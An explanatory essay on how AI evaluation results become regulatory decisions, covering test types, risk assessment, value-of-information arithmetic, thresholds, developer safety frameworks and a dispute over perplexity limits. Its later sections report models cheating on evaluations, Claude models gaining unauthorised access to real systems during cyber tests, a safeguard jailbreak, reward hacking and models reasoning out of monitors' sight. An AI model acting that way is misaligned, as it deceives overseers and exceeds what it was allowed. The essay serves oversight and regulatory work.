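# How AI evaluation findings become regulatory decisions

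## The path from a test result to a regulatory decision

An AI evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Developers run these tests on their own models, and since 2023 governments have run them too. Many check for dangerous capabilities, such as finding exploitable flaws in software, that could cause severe harm if people misused the system or lost control of it. Others test the safeguards, such as filters and access limits, that developers use to restrict those capabilities. Public authorities can act on a finding, which is a test result together with the claim about risk that someone draws from it.

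Governments sometimes act on a test result within days. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5, a three-day-old model from the American developer Anthropic, after learning that Amazon researchers had got around the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A test can also lead to no action, because testers miss the capability, readers misjudge the result, or other priorities take precedence, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out.

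### The main kinds of evaluation

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks an evaluation into parts, including a task, the system under test, its inputs, and a way of scoring its outputs. Testers have to describe the system closely, including its version, its settings, the tools it can use and how many queries it gets. The score applies to that combination, so if a developer gives the same model web access or extra training, the old score may no longer describe it.

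A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually with automatic scoring. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a suite of 95 narrow cybersecurity tasks at four levels of difficulty, covering skills such as cryptography and breaking into websites. It ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 through the suite and placed it among the strongest models it had tested, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In some benchmarks, the model works as an agent, using tools and planning many steps. A typical agentic task is to find a "flag", which is text that the testers have hidden in a target computer.

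Benchmarks are a cheap, fast way to test broadly, but they do not resemble real use very closely. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* warns against making strong claims based on automated tests alone. Draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), similarly notes that benchmarks cannot meet every objective, though it recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money.

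In red teaming, experts spend time trying to get harmful help from a model. AISI's experts may take the model through the known steps of a particular crime and see where it helps, or they may start from a broad goal such as "make a lot of money" and see how far the model gets. Red teaming gives a much richer picture than a score, but it takes a lot of skilled labour, so testers cover fewer areas and usually try each scenario only once.

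A human uplift study measures how much better people do at a task with the AI system than without it. Suppose two groups of novices get the same laboratory planning exercise, one with a chatbot and the other with only a search engine. The difference between their results is the uplift. The designers need a task that is harmless in itself and still informative about misuse, which is hard to find, and the studies are slow. But they come closest to what an official wants to know, which is whether the system makes anyone more dangerous than they already were. US guidance on them is very new: NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a first draft for comment on 24 November 2026. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term the agency now uses.)

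A safeguards test checks whether someone can get past a model's protections, and a technique that succeeds is called a jailbreak. After the June episode, Anthropic trained a new filter against the technique the Amazon researchers used, and reports that the filter stops it in more than 99% of cases. A safeguards test and a capability test can support different conclusions about the same model, since a very capable model may have strong filters and a weaker one may have almost none.

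Testers can combine these methods, as in a three-tier pilot scheme that UK AISI described. Automated tests come first and take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If they turn up something worrying, staff spend another week or two testing the model by hand. Full red teaming, and sometimes an uplift study, follows only for large jumps in capability or alarming results, and can take several weeks. The scheme saves effort, but it depends on the quicker tests catching what the slower ones would have caught. AISI treats whether they do as an open scientific question.

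### Who produces the results

Developers do most of the testing. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) observed that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, and that outsiders could not verify the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) still complained that safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. Two governments now publish tests of their own, so "entirely" is too strong, but the complaint about vendors is fair because an outside tester picked by the developer is only partly independent.

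Other results come from academic groups, private testing firms and, as with Fable 5, researchers at another company. These testers can check a developer's claims and choose for themselves which risks to examine. However, UK AISI judged that the science was not mature enough for outside tests to be used to certify safety.

AISI was founded in November 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its founding paper gave it no regulatory role. The UK government wrote that the institute would not declare any system safe or be responsible for release decisions.

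Its American counterpart sits inside NIST, part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. In autumn 2026 it became CAISSI, with "super intelligence" added to its title. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for national security risks, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A little oddly for a testing body, it is also responsible for guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

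CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is typical of the centre's work. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it. CAISI judged its overall capabilities to be level with those of GPT-5.2, a model about six months older, and described its performance on safeguards and security as mixed. The centre's list of tasks doesn't give it the power to order a developer to act on such a result. Government testers on both sides of the Atlantic therefore have to persuade someone else to act.

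### The decisions a finding can feed

A regulatory decision is a choice by a public authority that binds or formally addresses a developer or user. There are seven main types:

- A rule for a whole class of systems or companies. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, incorporates benchmarks in several provisions, as Carro and colleagues note.
- A licence, or the refusal of one, where the law forbids release without permission. New medicines and aircraft designs work this way.
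- An order to restrict a product or withdraw it.
- A condition on release, for example that the developer first strengthen a filter or serve only customers it has vetted.
- A procurement ban, which stops public bodies from buying a system. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, a US federal purchasing agency, to support evaluation at this stage, according to NIST.
- A public warning, which names a product and a concern and compels nobody.
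- A recorded choice not to act, in which the authority considers the finding, decides against any step and writes down why.

Inaction can count as a regulatory decision. Unless officials explain in writing why they did not act on a finding, outsiders cannot tell whether they judged the risk tolerable or never read the finding. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a simulation of the market for AI models, includes a regulator that picks one of seven options each month, including "none", and must explain every choice in two to four sentences. Another option is to commission an audit, so a decision may simply be a request for a further test.

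A developer's choice to delay a model, or its promise to share test results with officials, is not a regulatory decision. A finding may well prompt either one, and either may matter just as much in practice, but the developer can usually reverse it without anyone's permission.

### The seven steps

Between the test and the decision lies a chain of work:

1. Choose the test. Someone decides which capability or safeguard to examine, ideally by starting from a specific route to harm and asking what the system would contribute to it.
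2. Produce the result. Testers run the evaluation and record what they tested, how, and with what uncertainty.
3. Pass it on. The result has to reach a person with the power to act, which may mean crossing from a company to a government, or from one ministry or country to another.
4. Turn it into advice. Someone explains what the result means for the choices that the authority faces. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that researchers should work with policy professionals from the outset, because decision-makers need particular formats and standards of evidence that nobody can easily add afterwards.
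5. Weigh it. Officials set the finding against other evidence, against costs and benefits, and against what the public will accept.
6. Decide under a legal power. An authority can do only what some law permits, however alarming the finding.
7. Check the effect. Someone looks at whether the developer complied, whether the risk fell, and whether the finding had anything to do with it.

The chain can be shorter inside a single organisation. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) outlines one that runs from a risk assessment to test requirements, test runs, signals such as failure rates, and then a choice to deploy the system, block it, reduce its autonomy or undo a change. This chain has no separate steps for passing on the result or finding a legal power to act, which a company testing a system it controls does not need. A public authority usually needs both, because the people who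 test, advise and decide work in different institutions.

The time available can also be very short. The Chinese developer Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model jointly (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). An authority that wanted to influence the publication of the weights had eleven days to complete steps 1 to 6, because an order to withdraw a model achieves little once people have downloaded it.

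### Risk assessment and risk management

Step 5 contains two jobs, and the standard account of how they differ comes from chemical regulation. After bitter US disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, Congress asked for a study of whether to separate the scientists who estimate risks from the officials who write the rules. The resulting report was the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), often called the Red Book.

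*Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, a 1983 report by the US National Research Council, defined risk assessment as the use of facts to establish how exposure to a hazard affects people's health. It defined risk management as comparing policy options and choosing one, taking into account social, economic and political concerns as well as the science. The same distinction can be applied to AI, where risk assessment is the scientific judgement of how likely and how severe a harm is, and risk management is the choice of what to do about it.

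A test score is only part of a risk assessment. The National Research Council divided risk assessment into four parts: establishing whether a substance can cause harm, how the harm grows with the dose, how much of the substance people are exposed to, and the overall risk, including uncertainties. A benchmark result on hacking belongs near the start of such a sequence because it shows what a model can do under test conditions. Someone must still work out who would use the ability, against which defences, and how much they would gain over the tools they already have. UK AISI says it cannot translate evaluation results into risk assessments without rigorous modelling of the routes to harm.

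Estimating risks at low doses also requires judgement. The largest animal study on record in 1983 used 24,000 animals, and its designers aimed only to find the dose that raised tumour incidence by 1%. Regulators often cared about smaller risks, between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. To estimate these, scientists fitted curves to the data, but several curves fitted about equally well and gave very different answers at low doses. The committee accepted that choosing among them could involve policy as well as science, and it wanted agencies to explain the choice in writing. AI testers face a comparable problem when they use results from a test task to judge what would happen in a real attack.

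Two authorities could agree on the assessment and still decide differently. One might restrict a model that finds software flaws because attackers will use it, while the other might leave it on sale because defenders need it to repair those flaws. They disagree about how much risk is acceptable and what costs are reasonable to reduce it, which the National Research Council described as value judgements that risk management cannot avoid. Anthropic's new filter requires a similar judgement on a smaller scale. It blocks the Amazon technique almost every time, but it also interrupts more harmless programming work than before. Testers can measure both rates, but testing cannot determine how many interruptions are acceptable to block an attack.

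Whether to restrict a model also depends on what other models are available. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. An order restricting a closed model may therefore limit access to its cyber abilities for only a few months before a model with similar abilities is free to download. Whether that delay outweighs the drawbacks of the restriction depends on what defenders could do in that time.

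A threshold is a level of a measured result, fixed in advance, at which a stated action is due. Choosing the level and the action is still a risk management decision, because it requires a judgement about acceptable risk. With a threshold, people make that judgement earlier, when there may be more time and less pressure, which is a real advantage.

The committee asked agencies to keep assessment and management distinct in their thinking and their documents, but advised against moving assessment to an outside organisation, because assessors there would respond less well to regulators' need for timely reports. The AI institutes look rather like the arrangement it rejected. The comparison is imperfect, since the agencies of 1983 already had their own assessors, while the UK government set up AISI partly to build expertise that the state lacked. Still, the committee's concern about timeliness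 applies to any institute that runs tests to inform another body's decisions.

Regulatory science is the testing and review of evidence to support a regulator's decisions. The US Food and Drug Administration uses the term for work on the tools and standards it uses to judge the safety, efficacy, quality and performance of the products it regulates. Such work often uses the same methods as academic research, but the regulator's decision determines the question and frequently the deadline. NIST's draft guides to benchmarks and uplift studies are early regulatory science for AI, although they are voluntary and the benchmark guide is mainly for the technical staff who run the tests.

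## Fixing in advance which result would change which decision

Even a well-run test cannot improve a decision if officials would make the same choice whatever the result. They can discover this before spending the money by starting with the decision and working back to the test. The National Research Council gave this advice in *Science and Decisions* (2009), a report on how the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses risks. Agencies had tended to begin with a sign of harm and ask how large the risk was. The 2009 committee wanted them to begin with the options for reducing the harm, then ask how an assessment could help compare them. It kept one safeguard from the 1983 report. Officials could say which options they were considering, but their preferences should not influence the scientific results.

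Starting from the available decisions changes what testers look for. Once Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3, for example, the useful options were things like warning the owners of vulnerable software. Testers who started from those options would want to know which kinds of flaw the model finds most easily, and would care much less about its rank among other models.

### What a test is worth

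Decision theorists measure the usefulness of a test by its value of information. This is the expected value of the best act chosen after seeing the result, minus the expected value of the best act chosen without it. In symbols:

VOI = Σᵣ P(r) · maxₐ E[U | a, r] − maxₐ E[U | a]

Here r is a possible result, P(r) is its probability, a is an action the authority could take, and U is how good the outcome is, with costs counted as negative. The first term is the average of U across the possible results, weighted by their probabilities, when the authority takes the best action for each result. If the same action is best whatever the result, the two terms are equal and the test has no value.

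Suppose an authority must either allow the release of a new model or restrict it, and estimates a 5% chance that the model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model costs £500 million, releasing a harmless one costs nothing, and restricting either costs £30 million in lost benefits. Without a test, the expected cost of release is 0.05 × £500 million = £25 million. This is less than the £30 million cost of restriction, so the authority allows the release.

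Suppose the authority now has a test that flags 80% of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of harmless ones (its specificity). Among 1,000 models like this one, 50 are dangerous, and the test flags 40 of them. It also wrongly flags 95 of the 950 harmless models, so 40 of the 135 positive results, or about 30%, are correct. After a positive result, release has an expected cost of about 148, compared with 30 for restriction, so restriction is clearly better. After a negative result, the chance of danger falls to about 1%, and release is still best.

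Across the 1,000 models, the authority restricts 135, with a loss of 30 each, and releases ten dangerous ones, with a loss of 500 each. The total loss is 9,050, or about 9 per model. The test reduces the expected loss per model from 25 to 9, so it is worth about 16 per model, and its expense and delay together should not exceed that. Seven in ten of the restricted models are harmless, but the loss from restricting a model is small enough here to justify restricting them all.

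If the cost of restriction rose to 200, the test would be worth nothing, because the authority would allow the release after either result. A positive result would still raise the chance of danger to 30%, but the expected cost of release would then be 148, less than the cost of restriction. A test with 95% specificity could help, because a positive result would raise the chance to about 46%, enough to make restriction the better choice by a small margin. The original test is also worthless if restriction costs less than about 6, because the authority would then restrict the model even after a negative result.

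Even a perfect test is worth nothing to an authority that has no power to restrict a model, because release is its only option whatever the result. With the loss from restriction set at 30, the same test would be worth 23.5 to an authority that had that power. UK AISI and CAISI are close to the position of an authority without it, unless someone else acts on their results.

Officials can use this kind of calculation even though nobody knows the real figures for an AI model. In the first version of the example, restriction is better whenever the chance of danger exceeds 30/500, or 6%, so officials need to judge only whether a plausible result would move their estimate across that threshold. A test can also inform more than one decision, since a result that changes nothing this month might persuade a legislature to grant a new power next year. That is a legitimate reason to run a test, but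 it can easily be used to excuse any test, so testers who rely on it should be able to name the later decision.

### Where to set a threshold

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a measured result reaches a threshold. Most tests produce a score, so someone has to choose the cut-off for a positive result. Lowering the cut-off catches more of the dangerous models but produces more false alarms. The table extends the worked example with three invented cut-offs for one test. It gives the expected cost per model if the authority restricts every model that reaches the cut-off and releases the rest.

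| Cut-off | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models flagged | Cost if restriction costs 10 | Cost if restriction costs 30 | Cost if restriction costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 30% | 4.6 | 11.2 | 34.5 |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | 6.4 | 9.1 | 18.5 |
| High | 60% | 2% | 10.5 | 11.5 | 14.9 |
| No test | – | – | 10 | 25 | 25 |

The best cut-off depends on the loss from restricting a model. When that loss is 10, the low cut-off is best because false alarms do little damage. When it is 100, the high cut-off is best, even though it misses four in ten dangerous models.

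Developers set most of the capability thresholds now in use, each for its own models. Governments set some as well, such as China's pass marks for chatbots. Western legislators have mostly preferred to use the amount of computation that went into training a model, which is known before anyone tests it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) traced this preference to an assumption that developers get more advanced models by scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

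Training computation has quickly become outdated as a way to decide which models to regulate. The research group Epoch AI points out that the usual method counts computation for pretraining and post-training but often leaves out other work that makes models more capable, such as generating synthetic training data. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Since June, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Lowering the threshold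 would bring more models under the rules for a while, but algorithms would keep improving, so legislators would probably have to lower it again.

### What developers promise in their safety frameworks

After a 2024 international summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks from their models. Developers tie test results to actions mainly in these frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

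The scheme they used as a standard pairs two thresholds. One is for a key risk indicator, a measurable stand-in for the level of risk, such as a score on a hacking test. The other is for a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. For instance, a developer might promise that once an AI model can complete a certain simulated attack, its filters will stop at least 99% of attempts to use it that way. The developer should model how the harm would happen to show that meeting the control threshold keeps the remaining risk tolerable, and should leave a safety margin in case capabilities develop sooner than expected. If it cannot meet the control threshold, it should pause development or deployment until it can.

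Few of the frameworks come close to this. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere had the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve for each criterion would score 54% overall, but it would score only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the part that covers thresholds. So companies could improve their governance a great deal by copying each other, but they have fewer good examples of thresholds to copy.

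Much of the trouble is in the wording. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words like "severe" with no stated way to measure severity. Most frameworks said the company "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". It was often unclear who would make the final decision. Several companies judged their risks relative to those of competitors, which would let standards fall across the industry without anyone breaking a promise. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened in later versions without clear justification.

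The scores measure documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. Staff at SaferAI wrote the study, and SaferAI also developed the standard it applies, which is demanding for a young industry. But the finding about vague wording doesn't depend on the scoring. An outsider cannot predict from "may consider" which result would lead to which action. The wording now has legal consequences too, since California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation.

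### The dispute over perplexity

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow down together. His call left open how to measure their speed, as the German site KIberblick noted in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

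Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity, also known as pretraining loss, is the average over the passage of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2.

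Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. These would be promises between companies, not regulatory decisions, but any authority setting a threshold for general capability would also have to choose what to measure.

Log-perplexity is an attractive measure because it sums up a broad range of abilities in one number and keeps falling after models have reached the top of ordinary benchmarks. Developers can also measure it early, before reinforcement learning, the second main stage of training, in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and carry out tasks. OpenAI published figures for 13 models, measured on its own source code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis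 for the testing organisation METR, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI had an unreleased model at 0.732 in November. At the recent pace, its models would reach 0.70 within about three months, leaving developers little time to agree on a limit there. Pachocki also wrote that he did not know what the new capabilities would be and that developers might not be testing for them yet. This uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it makes the "then" half of an if-then commitment very hard to write. Perplexity can show that a model is likely to be more capable in general, but an official deciding whether to restrict the model needs to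 know which specific things it can do.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, the first being that it does not account for reinforcement learning. The figures below, which 机器之心 reported from Kaplan's post, compare the log-perplexity of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

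| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) drew a similar conclusion from OpenAI's graph, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together despite nearly three years of progress between them.

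Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the finished model, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or by adding a second training objective. Customers do not pay for low loss, so the developer would lose nothing. Lowering a broad capability score is harder, because the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the one it had. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, gave the extreme example of a model that assigned no probability to the letter "Z", which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might struggle to tell whether an unusual training objective was meant to make the loss look worse. Davidmanheim disagreed in part, arguing in a comment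 that perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, except by deliberate sabotage.

Comparing companies is also difficult, even when everyone acts in good faith. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this would not be hard. Larsen and colleagues agreed that a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset, though Pachocki had not named anyone to run the tests or settle disputes. The published figures cannot be used for comparison as they stand. Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra has one of 0.761, yet Anthropic's index puts them only three points apart.

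The third objection concerns how developers would respond to a limit. Kaplan expects them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers the riskier stage. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to raise its score in ways nobody intended. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, scores for misaligned behaviour fell as the pretrained model became stronger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan acknowledged that this is weak evidence, because Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to notice that it was being tested. OpenAI's main worry, by contrast, is that better pretraining lets models do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepted that this happens but thought the models used as monitors would improve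 too.

The objection about reinforcement learning seems to me the one best supported by the published data, and it rules out perplexity as the only measure. But Pachocki had asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so the two companies are closer in their positions than the exchange suggests. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of overall capability after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise wanted monitoring and AI's share of development work to get at least as much attention as the usual performance measures. Larsen and colleagues thought a perplexity limit would do some good if a reasonable third party ran it. They preferred other ways of slowing down, partly because developers could keep discovering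 better training methods under a limit and then use them all at once when it ended.

### Fixed thresholds or judgement case by case

A fixed threshold saves time, which matters most when an authority has only days to act, as with Kimi K3. Developers can also plan around a published threshold. If a model crosses it and nothing happens, outsiders can see that someone broke a commitment, which they couldn't do if the promise were only to act "as appropriate". Drafters also have to write down an action for each result, which helps them notice when a planned test has no action attached to it.

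The main argument for judgement is that measures and circumstances change quickly. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations now misses models it was meant to catch, and a perplexity limit would have stopped the wrong OpenAI model. The costs and benefits of a restriction also change, for instance when a comparable open-weight model appears. In the table of cut-offs, when restriction costs 100, an authority that automatically follows the low cut-off has an average cost of 34.5 per model, compared with 25 if it had no test. If it were free to ignore a weak positive result, it would release the model and keep the average cost at 25. Leaving aside the cost of testing, a test can make an authority worse off on average only if the authority uses the result badly or a rigid rule dictates its response.

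A threshold can't cover a danger that nobody has thought of. Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues studied scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, so a regulator that relied entirely on these companies' thresholds would have little protection against unforeseen dangers.

Still, discretion is easy to abuse. An official or a developer under commercial pressure can nearly always find a reason to wait for one more test, and the unexplained weakening of the safety frameworks suggests that written commitments can erode too. The worked example suggests a sensible compromise, in which officials have more discretion over more disruptive actions. A second test or a two-week delay causes little disruption and can be undone, so a low threshold can trigger it automatically. Perplexity could be used for this threshold, since a developer can measure it early enough to call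 in testers before the model is finished. Withdrawing a model from sale is far more disruptive and needs stronger evidence. For withdrawal, a threshold works better if crossing it requires officials to decide by a fixed date and to give written reasons if they choose not to act.

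## Making a result a regulator can rely on

Officials can follow a threshold and still make a bad decision if the score is misleading. They seldom have the means to rerun a test, but they can ask the people who ran it what it measured, how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities, what baseline they used, how uncertain the number is, whether anyone has repeated the test, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. A result can still be useful when some of the answers are poor. For example, a rushed test that finds a dangerous ability can be good evidence that the model is dangerous, but if it finds none, that is poor evidence that the model is safe.

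### What the test measured

A test has construct validity if it measures what its users think it measures. In a cyber test, finding the flag should show hacking skill, but a model can sometimes find it by a shortcut. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model the institute had checked tried to cheat, meaning it went outside the task's scope or broke the rules to reach the goal. Some models searched the web for the solution, and some attacked machines that weren't the target. The rates ran from 7.8% of 475 runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

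Successful cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and as far as they know, they have not missed any successful cheating. Cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. If testers have not checked for cheating, an official can conclude from a high score only that the model completed the tasks somehow. That may still be worrying, because a model that breaks rules to reach a goal poses a different danger. The remedy for that danger would be to limit what agents can reach on a network, since a filter on hacking requests would do little.

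The test also has to cover enough of the ability it is meant to measure. UK AISI found that performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in cryptography doesn't show that a model is bad at breaking into websites. A jailbreak is also narrow evidence, because it shows that a filter can fail but not how much an attacker would gain. People disputed how serious the Fable 5 finding was.

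### How hard the testers tried

Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation. Testers can reword the prompts, supply tools, train the model further on the kind of task they are testing, switch off its safeguards, or let it work for longer. AISI found that raising the cap on the computation an agent may use changes how capable it appears and even how fast the whole field seems to be advancing. So in July the institute advised officials to read any cyber result together with its computing budget, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The institute added that the most informative tests may be expensive.

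A small testing budget limits what an official can conclude from a model's failure more than from its success. If the model completes a simulated attack, the official can conclude that it has the ability, but if it fails, the official can conclude only that it failed with that much effort. If testers spent £50 on each attempt and a criminal group could afford £5,000, the failure would be very weak evidence about what the group could do. Testers can also overestimate a model's ability by refining their prompts on the same tasks they later use for scoring, so UK AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

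Switching off safeguards is reasonable when the aim is to measure a model's underlying ability, but the result then describes a system that the public cannot use. OpenAI (2026) made this point in August about outside tests of its models. An official deciding whether to restrict a public product also needs to know how well the safeguards hold. For other decisions, the result without safeguards is the right one, for instance when the concern is that someone will steal the model or that the developer's own staff will run it without them.

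### The comparison

A score of 60% on a hacking test means little by itself. Comparing the model with others helps an official judge whether restricting it would keep the ability away from attackers. For example, the joint British and American test found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models. Publishing its weights would not give attackers the best hacking model, but they could keep their copies permanently and remove any safeguards.

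For uplift studies, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend testing people alone, the AI alone, and people working with the AI. The people working alone should have web search and other ordinary tools, because otherwise the study credits the model with help that anyone could find online. The results give an uplift ratio:

U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

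If 10% of novices succeed unaided and 50% succeed with the model, the ratio U is 5. U is also 5 if the model raises success from 0.1% to 0.5%, which may matter far less, so an official needs to see both rates as well as the ratio. If nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. In a small study, an infinite ratio could also be due to chance. When the true unaided success rate is 5%, a group of 20 people will have no successes about 36% of the time.

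Testing the AI alone also helps show how much the user's skill matters. If the AI does as well alone as with a novice, skill hardly matters, and many more people could cause the harm. If it needs an expert to guide it, the authority might get most of the benefit of a restriction by vetting a fairly small number of customers.

### How uncertain the number is

Red teamers at UK AISI usually try each scenario only once. At a 95% confidence level, one failed attempt is compatible with any success rate up to 95%. Ten failures in ten attempts lower that limit to 26%, and a hundred in a hundred lower it to 3%. Even 3% may be too high if attackers can try as often as they like, since a hundred independent attempts would give them a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

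A finding of "no significant uplift" may only mean that the study was too small. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that researchers running safety studies should worry more about missing a real danger than about raising a false alarm. They want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, such as an uplift ratio of 5. When a study finds nothing, they recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers set a range of acceptably small effects in advance, then check whether the data rule out effects outside it. An official can use a statement like "uplift is very unlikely to exceed 1.5", but can conclude almost nothing from "no significant difference" among 20 volunteers. Choosing 1.5 or 5 as the limit is a risk management decision, so the official should make it, preferably before the study begins.

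### Whether someone else can repeat it

To repeat a test, a second team needs the exact version of the model and the same settings, tools and computing budget. It also needs the tasks, which testers are often right to keep secret, since a published task can end up in a model's training data or give criminals ideas. Testers can partly solve this problem by sharing tasks with each other confidentially. Anyone can retest an open-weight model, but retesting a closed one usually requires the developer's cooperation.

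Preparing for an outside review can expose mistakes before the review begins. In July 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations and reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left them online. In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR, staff found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the subsequent search of some 481 million transcripts, which found no further case as serious.

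An official who read the July report could have concluded that there were at least three incidents, but could not have ruled out more. An alarming result that nobody has repeated can still justify a short delay while a second team runs the test, but it can hardly justify withdrawing a product.

### Whether it holds outside the laboratory

External validity is the extent to which a result holds outside the test conditions. It is weakest for tests of loss of control, where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what an AI system does. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice on general-purpose models have to assess four systemic risks, and loss of control is among them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to it.

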